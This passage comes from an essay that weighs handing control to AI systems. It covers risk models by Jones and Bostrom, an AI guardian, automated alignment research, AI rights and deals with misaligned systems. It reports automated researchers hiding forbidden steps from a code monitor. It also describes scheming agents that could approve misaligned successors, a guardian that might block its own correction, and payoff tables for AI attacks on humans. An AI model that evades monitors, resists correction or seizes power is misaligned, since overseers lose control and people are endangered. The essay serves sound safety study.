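| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold to raise v from 6 to 10. With γ = 2, v rises almost in proportion to consumption, so consumption only has to grow by 57%.

If the yearly risk (δ) is 2%, another year of AI costs 12% of a year's consumption, which is more than the growth it brings, so society should never start using AI under any of the three values of γ. Nobody knows the real risk to within a factor of two, yet a person with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if δ were 1% and none if it were 2%.

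Poorer people have more to gain from growth. If people at half the American level of consumption have γ = 2 and face a yearly risk of 1%, the same formula implies about 11 years of AI growth and a total extinction risk of about 11%. Whether anyone is entitled to accept such a risk on behalf of others is a separate question.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at the start or succeeds. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, giving a life expectancy of 100 years. He asks how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth, and how the answer changes if AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years. He includes an extreme case, a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

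| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who already live comfortably gain little from consuming more. Longer lives justify a far larger risk. Jones explains that extinction and ordinary mortality are "in the same units". Both cost people years of life, so a reduction in one can offset an increase in the other, and the diminishing value of consumption does not reduce that benefit.

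The size of the jump follows from Jones's numbers. He gives later years less weight, partly because of impatience and partly because people will have died by then. After allowing for births, the weight shrinks by 2% a year, or 1.5% if the death rate is halved. When the weight shrinks at a rate r, a steady benefit is worth 1/r years of that benefit in total, so halving the death rate raises the value of the future from 50 years' worth to about 67. A 25% chance of extinction reduces 67 to about 50, the value without the gamble. The survivors' richer lives account for the last few percentage points of the jump.

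Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. Jones lowers the discount rate in the singularity case with γ = 2. If AI has no effect on mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction now counts for more. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, partly because he holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

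These cutoffs all come from a choice between using AI now and never using it. Someone who would accept a 91% risk rather than give up longer lives permanently should still prefer to wait ten years and get them at a 5% risk. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety research can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of pausing to Jones's model. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

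Jones also notes that his planner is indifferent between 10% of the population dying and a 10% chance that everybody dies, because each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and would accept less extinction risk than the limits in his tables.

### Bostrom on the cost of delay

Nick Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about delay, depending on whose interests he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live, which philosophers call an impersonal perspective. From this perspective, even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth as much as ten million of those years, far more than would be lost in a delay of a few decades.

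In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive now, many of whom could die during a delay of a few decades. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to find cures for all diseases, including ageing. He compares developing AI to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease who will certainly die without it, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

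He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep people's death rates at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

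The 97% limit depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. At Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3%, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 present years and 40 are worth about 18. The limit then falls to about 44%.

Bostrom next adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives the best delay in his model. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a 20% risk becomes 18% after one year.

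| Yearly fall in the risk | Discount rate | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| None | 3% | Launch now | Launch now | Never | Never |
| 1% | 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 1% | 3% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 0% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
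| 10% | 3% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 0% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When waiting is an option, the model supports much more caution than the 97% figure suggests. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, people who do not discount the future should wait nine years, until the risk is below 19%. Delays are longest when research makes slow but steady progress, because a short wait is enough if progress is fast and waiting achieves little if there is hardly any.

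Without discounting, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than m₀(1 − P) − m₁, where P is the current risk and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With Bostrom's numbers and a risk of 20%, the threshold is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 percentage points.

This probably overstates the cost of a short delay. Bostrom gets his death rate of 2.5% a year by spreading the 40 remaining years evenly, as if a child were as likely to die this year as a grandparent. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the world's population. With that death rate, a year's wait only has to reduce a 20% risk by about half a percentage point. (Over a delay of several decades the difference would shrink, because the people alive today would grow old.)

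Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a superintelligent system, because they can then study it and use it in their research. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk today is 20%, and research reduces it by 5% a year until then and by much more in the months that follow. On his assumptions, developers should pause for about nine months before deployment. If they could build the system now instead, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years.

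He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and more speculative questions, such as whether digital minds matter morally. He also warns that governments could carry out a pause badly, for example by exempting the military or making it permanent.

The 2026 paper answers a different question from the 2003 argument, so it does not retract it. Some gambles may be justified even when we consider humanity as a whole. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. The same model implies that selfish people who want to survive should accept a higher risk.

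### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where readers mostly objected to whose interests it counted. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that besides long and healthy lives, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. He expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for speed, whatever its caveats. Within days, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

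Bostrom replied that he considers this only part of a more plausible moral view. He agreed that concern for children favours waiting but pointed out that concern for elderly parents favours moving quickly. Another commenter defended the focus on living people, citing falling birth rates as evidence that most people care far more about their families than about distant descendants. But people can care less about future people and still care a great deal about extinction. One critic asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, though it would be no loss on a strict version of Bostrom's assumption.

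The same critic observed that earlier generations could have used this reasoning to bet everything on a slim chance of immortality. If they had, humanity might have died out long ago.

Other readers pointed out that some outcomes would be worse than death. A small group might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and the medicine that lets people live for 1,400 years could also prolong their suffering. If every failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the 97% limit would fall to about 49%.

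Bostrom's model also implies that the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy, because they have less time to wait. Some older people do not want it sooner. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, gives his age as 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The objection most relevant to a handover is about alternatives to superintelligence. One reader complained that Bostrom models safety research in detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without it. He does calculate how much longer to wait if medicine did. If a superintelligent system already exists and carries a 50% risk, and other medicine cuts the death rate to the level he expects from a successful launch, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a lower discount rate.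 He said progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, though it has been slow so far.

### Which benefits need a handover

Jones's models have no variable for who makes the decisions. In them, society either uses AI or does not, and the risk is the same whether people approve each step or the system runs everything. Bostrom separates building a system from deploying it, and his advice to pause in between is an argument against handing over control quickly. But he treats full deployment as a single event, without distinguishing uses that people supervise from uses that they don't.

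Supporters of giving AI systems control have to compare it with having the same systems make proposals for people to approve. Giving them control is justified only if the extra benefit of their having authority outweighs the extra risk. The result of this comparison depends on whether the expected benefit is longer lives or faster growth.

An AI system could design a treatment for Alzheimer's disease without authority over anything. Researchers would read the proposal, laboratories would make the drug, and doctors would test it on volunteers. If each review took a week, the reviews would add little time to trials that last years. Bostrom expects clinical trials and worldwide distribution to slow the effect of new medicine on death rates, at least before superintelligence. He also mentions that anti-ageing treatments might come from specialised uses of advanced AI that do not require full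 deployment. In that case, people could enjoy the largest benefit in both his model and Jones's before deciding whether to hand over control, and they would then have less reason to risk it.

A superintelligent system might produce thousands of proposals a day, many of them too difficult for any scientist to follow. Reviewers would fall behind, and some patients would die waiting for treatments that an autonomous system could have delivered sooner. By Bostrom's numbers, human approval would still be worth keeping even if it delayed the whole gain in life expectancy by a year, provided it reduced the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%.

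People can also find out whether a drug works without understanding it, because a trial can show that patients who took it lived longer. A plan to reorganise a country's economy is much harder to test in a trial, so approval offers less protection there, and the argument for letting the AI system decide is weaker.

Economic growth depends more on AI autonomy than the other benefits do, because waiting for human decisions would slow an otherwise automated economy. Growiec and Prettner expect that if humans did not have to make those decisions, output would grow about as fast as the stock of computing hardware, a rate they estimate at 20–30% a year from historical trends.

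Jones's second model can show how much that lost growth is worth. Suppose the economy would grow by 25% a year under autonomous AI systems and by 5% if people had to approve their decisions, with no difference in death rates. Even at the slower rate, consumption would double every 14 years. The faster growth justifies an added extinction risk of at most about 3% if γ is 2, and about 1% if γ is 3. Anyone who thinks that misaligned AI is likely to cause extinction will probably expect a handover to add more risk than this.

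With nearly logarithmic utility, however, the same gain in growth would justify an added risk of about 50%. The economic case for a handover therefore rests mostly on the assumption that people never come close to having enough. Jones finds this assumption's consequences unappealing because it implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

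Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion when they ask what a benevolent planner acting for humanity would do. A planner with realistic risk aversion would give up a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might choose not to build AI capable of running the economy if that risk could not be eliminated. A planner willing to do without the technology should also be willing to use it more slowly.

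## The case for giving AI systems power in order to reduce the risk

Even a planner who would give up wealth to make extinction less likely might hand control to AI systems if, once in power, they removed more danger than they added. Three main proposals rely on this risk-reduction premise. The first would have an AI system guard the world against dangerous technology, including other AI. The second would have AI systems do the research needed to make their successors safe. The third would give misaligned systems legal rights, so that they gain more by trading with people than by fighting them.

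### An AI system as guardian

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited AI system with the goal of "keeping things on the planet under control". It would delay the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, while people work out how to make the Singularity go well. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel (2012) gives the system mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. It would also control the world's robots, block technology that might hinder it, and hand over control to another AI system at a set time.

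Nick Bostrom gave a more general reason for such powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He suggests that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly destroy itself unless the world changes how it is governed. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Punishment would not be enough, because a handful of people willing to die could destroy city after city. The police would have to watch everybody to stop every attempt in advance. In one arrangement he describes, people wear devices that record them all day, and AI software passes suspicious recordings to human officers.

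The same reasoning would apply to AI if a small group could build a system capable of killing everyone. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that careful developers' own well-behaved AI may not be enough to defend against such a system. An out-of-control system can break laws and endanger bystanders, while the defenders obey the law and closely supervise their own systems.

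Suppose a misaligned AI system copies itself onto computers in forty countries. To stop it, an AI defender has to find the copies through surveillance, enter computers without their owners' consent, and perhaps use force against people protecting them. If the copies spread within minutes, officials cannot approve each step in time. The argument for letting the defender act alone is then the same as for a missile defence system, except that the defender needs powers over the whole world.

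A guardian with those powers would already have most of what a misaligned system needs to take over. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence outside human control could itself become the ruler of the international order. Goertzel's safeguards could increase this risk. A system that blocks anything likely to hinder its work might also block the engineers who try to correct it, and people would have to trust it to step down on the scheduled date. Developers would have to solve most of the problems that the guardian was supposed to give them time to solve before they could build one that deserves this trust.

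Goertzel accepts that his AI nanny would be dangerous but thinks the alternatives could be worse. He also expects a limited system to be easier to build safely than an unlimited one. This is a reasonable reply if the nanny only has to prevent others from building superintelligence, since it would not need to outwit a superintelligence. But developing very advanced AI takes many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide, so human inspectors with much simpler AI tools might find them. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI could help monitor arms control agreements, and a system that only reports violations leaves the use of force to people.

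The choice between an autonomous and a supervised guardian depends on how much extinction risk each removes and how much it adds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the risk is 20% without a guardian. An autonomous guardian would remove 90% of that risk but has a 10% chance of causing extinction itself. The total risk falls to 11.8% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02), so this guardian is better than none. A supervised guardian is slower and removes only 60% of the original risk, but it has only a 2% chance of causing extinction, so the total is lower, at 9.8%. If supervision slowed the guardian so much that it removed only 40% of the original risk, the total would be 13.8% and the autonomous guardian would be better.

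The original risk and the guardian's own risk both depend on how hard it is to align AI, though these calculations treat them as separate. Someone who puts the original risk at 20% because they think alignment is very difficult should also think the guardian is quite likely to go wrong. The proposal makes the most sense to people who mainly fear human misuse or careless developers, and who think a careful developer could align a powerful system.

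### Safety research by AI systems

Joseph Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI Safety* (2025) argues for having AI systems work on safety. If AI speeds up research on making AI more capable, safety research that relies on human labour alone will fall behind. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI systems are capable enough to transform safety research but too weak to overpower people who take precautions.

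*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the plan in order to criticise it. Developers first build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The agents then gather evidence about whether the next generation is safe, and each generation does more of this work than the last. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand over primary responsibility for the research. Until then, people can delegate the work while keeping that responsibility themselves.

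Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested something like the early stages. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, and had them train smaller models to misbehave less. They chose ten alignment failures:

- deception
- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false beliefs
- jailbreaks, in which a model complies with a harmful request in disguise
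- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing
- power seeking
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- concealing uncertainty

Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code for rule-breaking. The researcher then trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor, and a separate evaluator scored it.

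A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. If a model rose from 60% to 90% on a test, the method had closed three-quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results so that a method scored zero overall if it made no progress on any one of them. They rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

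For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception it closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the humans, according to Anthropic. New automated researchers that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

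The comparison with people was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the automated score was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. A laboratory might not care about this difference, since much of the reason to automate is that repeated attempts are cheap. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the humans $150.

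A more serious limit is that people had already turned each failure into a set of tests, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose these problems. The automated researchers had no say in what counted as success and could not score their own work. Even so, monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and in some of those runs the researcher had hidden a forbidden step to get its method past the reviewer. The results are good evidence for delegating this kind of research under tight controls, but little evidence of what would happen if AI systems also set the tests.

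### Trusting a system to check its successor

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe, people check the first agent, that agent helps show that the second is safe, the second helps show that the third is safe, and so on up to superintelligence. If the first agent is secretly misaligned, it could sabotage the research and approve a successor that shares its goals. Bowkis and colleagues set this danger aside and argue that the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming.

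They worry about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new system is safe. Researchers cannot safely give the system a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty in tests, and judge how much these reveal. If people reward agents for research that looks right, the agents will learn to produce it, and the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

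Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 1% of the time, but if both have the same blind spot, the figure is still 10%. AI agents with the same training are especially likely to share blind spots. They can also make mistakes that no human reviewer would look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

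The risk of error also accumulates along the chain. If each safety assessment had an independent 95% chance of being correct, ten in a row would all be correct only about 60% of the time. Human scientists can usually correct their mistakes later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and abandoned it after experiments contradicted it. A mistaken belief that a superintelligence is safe could lead people to deploy it, and they might not survive to correct the mistake.

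Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible solutions. The first is to train agents on research that people can check and rely on the same good habits carrying over to research that they can't. Nobody can confirm this directly, so researchers would have to predict whether it happens. The second is scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise work that is too hard for them to judge unaided, for example by dividing a question into parts they can check or having two AI systems argue opposite sides. Existing methods have no good solution to shared blind spots, because every part of an argument may look sound even though the whole is not.

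Automated researchers could help find better methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that AI agents working on scalable oversight outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. But a method that works when researchers can measure the strong model's performance may fail when they can't. Anthropic also found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which is worrying for a laboratory that plans to use large teams of them for research.

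In a less ambitious version of the plan, AI systems do most of the experiments, but people still decide whether the evidence is good enough to deploy the next system. This would be slower, and people would make errors too, but they could stop when they no longer understood the evidence. The case for handing over that decision depends on having too little time to wait, so it relies on the competition premise as well as on AI systems being useful researchers.

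### Property and contract rights

The two proposals so far require AI systems that are at least roughly aligned. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) asks what the law could do if companies build misaligned systems anyway. It focuses on systems of "moderate power", which people cannot reliably control but which might still lose a fight with humanity.

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. The owner has a strong incentive to shut down or retrain a partly misaligned system, because a better-aligned one would be more useful. If the system resisted, the state would side with the owner. The system could not achieve its goals after being shut down, so it has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation with a payoff table in which only the order of the numbers matters.

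| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

An attack here means an attempt to permanently disempower the other side. For humans, this includes shutting the AI system down or retraining it. If humans attack, the system gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans don't attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the system in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threats of punishment cannot prevent this, because the system already expects humans to destroy it if they can.

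Salib and Goldstein show that a law against deleting AI systems would be a fragile remedy. Suppose the law lets owners keep an obedient system at work but forces them to treat it better, so that the system gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The system then prefers obeying to fighting, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the system alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of the 3,999 could give the system more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The system would also have reason to expect humans to withdraw a protection that costs them money.

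Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, all of which companies already have. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Courts could enforce a bargain of that size, but not a general promise not to destroy humanity, since no courts would be left after the breach. These rights would give AI systems a limited kind of control, because a system would use its property without anyone checking each decision.

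In the model, every trade gives each side 3 units, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001 units, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

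Now each side does best by trading if the other side trades. But each still does best by attacking if it expects an attack, so peace depends on trust. If V is the total that each side expects to gain from trade, the table implies that trading is the better choice when the probability that the other side will also trade is above 1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000). With 1,667 expected trades, this threshold is 99.9%. It falls to 50% with 2,000 expected trades, worth 6,000 to each side, and to about 17% with gains of 10,000. Small gains from trade would therefore do little to keep the peace, but very large gains could do a lot, and Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to become enormous.

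They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. This holds only if the discount is small, which in this model means below 0.06% per trade. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 (3 ÷ 0.001), and attacking remains better. A system that trades every few seconds could easily stay below the limit, but one that expects its owner to replace it next month might not.

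### When AI no longer needs people

The gains from trade also depend on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even if AI systems become better at every task. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires an accountant for $300, although the accountant takes twice as long. An AI system with a limited supply of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its computers and keep its chips for work that it values more.

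The example works because the accountant does not use up the lawyer's scarce time. If the AI system is short of energy instead of chips, people compete with it for what it needs most. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. They think a very capable system might end the shortage by inventing better power stations, but it might have no reason to wait.

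Even if people have something to sell, comparative advantage shows only that an AI system gains more from trading with them than from ignoring them. The system could also take what they own. The lawyer might save $300 by forcing the accountant to work for nothing, but the police would stop her. If a system could overpower the police, peace would depend on how much it would lose by fighting and how much it would gain by keeping people alive. Once it would lose little by attacking and people have little left to offer, the argument for rights fails. Salib and Goldstein write that "[w]e are dead either way" if AI systems have already reached this point by the time people consider giving them rights.

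A limited grant of rights could itself help a system reach that point, if the system spent its earnings on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful system without rights would attack anyway, so rights at worst delay the conflict. This follows from their payoff table, but people who think they could contain such a system, or persuade companies not to build it, have no reason to accept the table. In their view, the delay could turn a fight that humanity might have won into one it would certainly lose.

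To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not improve their own capabilities without human oversight, or invest in weapons or political influence, and they would have to disclose how they use their computing power. They would also have no right to privacy or to unlimited copying. A system with property has something to lose, so fines can deter it. People could also deter an attack with an off switch that works some of the time, or a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover.

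Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights before AI systems become dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate. They are not very worried about granting them too soon, because they expect people to unite against AI systems and override the rights if something frightening happens. But AI systems could expect this too, and the easier it is for people to withdraw the rights, the less reason a misaligned system has to rely on them. If people cannot withdraw them, a mistake is much harder to correct.

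### Bargains with misaligned systems

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies theories of war between states to the same conflict. War destroys things that both sides want, so both should usually prefer some peaceful division to fighting. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

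Such a bargain can exist even when one side is much stronger, but it may not be attractive. If an AI system had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, it would expect to get about 98% of them by fighting, which would leave humans at most about 2% in a settlement. Humans would expect about 1% from fighting. A 2% share might be enough to live on in a much richer world, but the AI system would still control nearly everything.

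Goldstein thinks two familiar causes of war would be especially serious between humans and AI. The first is poor information. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so each side may overestimate its chance of winning and demand too much. The second is that neither side can commit to a bargain when the balance of power is changing. If AI systems are becoming stronger every month, humans may attack while they still can, for fear that the systems will demand more next year. Better measurements of AI capabilities would help with the first problem, and limits on how fast they grow would help with the second. Both remedies keep power away from AI systems, at least for a time.

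A more modest idea is to make deals with individual systems that are still too weak to take over. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris discuss offering a misaligned system a reward if it reveals its misalignment or does honest work on safety. The system might accept because it has little to gain by waiting, since its developer may soon replace it with a successor that has different goals.

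Whether a misaligned AI system would accept a reward for admitting its misalignment depends on its goals. Suppose it thinks it has a 5% chance of taking over the world, and its developer offers it 1% of the world's future resources for a confession. If it values every extra resource equally, it will refuse, since a 5% chance of everything is worth five times as much. If it could achieve most of its goals with a small share, it should accept. Developers would not know which kind of system they were dealing with, but they would lose little if it refused. They would also need a way to check confessions, or an aligned system could claim to be misaligned to collect the reward.

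The system has to believe the promise as well. It cannot sue if the developer breaks the promise, and it may mistake the offer for a test, since developers often test AI systems in invented situations. A developer could make the offer more credible by keeping its promises to earlier systems, or by putting money in a trust managed by people it cannot overrule. The trust could withhold payment until people were confident that payment was safe. The system would then have a reason to cooperate without controlling anything in the meantime.

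## The case that handing over control is an avoidable mistake

People who propose a guardian, automated researchers or bargains with misaligned systems assume that somebody will soon build AI dangerous enough to require such measures. Many people who fear extinction think governments should instead prevent anyone from building it. They see no benefit in winning a race to deploy systems that nobody can control, because those systems would endanger the winner as much as the loser. They also argue that calling the race inevitable makes it harder to prevent.

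Most of this writing is about whether to build superintelligence, so it applies less directly to handing over control. A country could in principle build a superintelligent system and let it act only with human approval. In a military race, though, the need for speed would pressure the country to drop that rule.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every cognitive task. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They argue that two assumptions supporters of a race must make also imply that the race would be extremely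 dangerous. They do not try to show that superintelligence is likely or that it would be hard to control.

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. This requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match gradual progress or intervene before it was complete. The second assumption is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care more about survival than conquest. If China's government did not understand what superintelligence could do, it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to hurry.

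If the United States were close to success, China's leaders would believe that they would soon be unable to deter an attack, so they would have a reason to strike American data centres and chip factories while they still could. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such a strike. China might not realise what is at stake, but that contradicts the second assumption. The United States might keep its project secret, but a project that large uses too much electricity and equipment to hide. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety. Better security against spies would stop China from erasing the American lead by stealing research, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

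A decisive advantage would also make losing control worse, since a system that could defeat the world's strongest armies could defeat its owner's army too. Katzke and Futerman think it would also make losing control more likely. If AI capabilities leapt suddenly, developers would have little time to find new methods of control when the old ones stopped working. Part of a superintelligent system's military value is also that it could act by itself, unlike nuclear weapons, which people have to launch. A country that wanted the full advantage would therefore have to hand over a good deal of control.

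Even if the United States beat China, avoided war and kept control of its system, it could still lose the democracy it was trying to protect. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as the United States had over its rivals, and could use it to stage a coup. Because developers in a race work quickly and in secret, the public would have little chance to set limits beforehand.

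Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections could therefore miss many violations and still be useful. Katzke and Futerman expect an agreement limited to superintelligence to be easier to check than one covering all military AI, because it would concern only the largest data centres and no country's economy would depend on superintelligence yet.

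### Where a supporter of racing can resist

The result depends most on what a country expects to get if it races alone. If that payoff were 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the two countries would again face a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country racing alone to build advanced AI has a 20% chance of provoking a war, then a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, then a 10% chance of a coup. It has about a 65% chance of avoiding all three and dominating the world. A government that only wants to survive should refuse this gamble if its rival is holding back, because it is already fairly safe. A government that wants to dominate, or that expects its rival to break its word in a few years, might accept. Supporters of racing usually describe American aims as defensive, but they can argue that China's are not.

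Even a defensive government may decide to race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, although this endangers everyone. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10% would reverse the decision, so the example supports making such an agreement early.

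Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose a race, are less sure about the danger of preventive war. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for some time, and find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. An attack would be more likely if one side's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Supporters of racing can take these doubts as a sign that preventive war is less of a danger than Katzke and Futerman think. But leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are also unlikely to take precautions against losing control of it.

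A supporter could also drop the claim that superintelligence would be decisive and argue only that the United States should stay ahead in technology. Katzke and Futerman do not object to that, but an ordinary technological lead is worth much less than a decisive one and would hardly justify a serious risk of extinction.

### Whether winning would bring the prize

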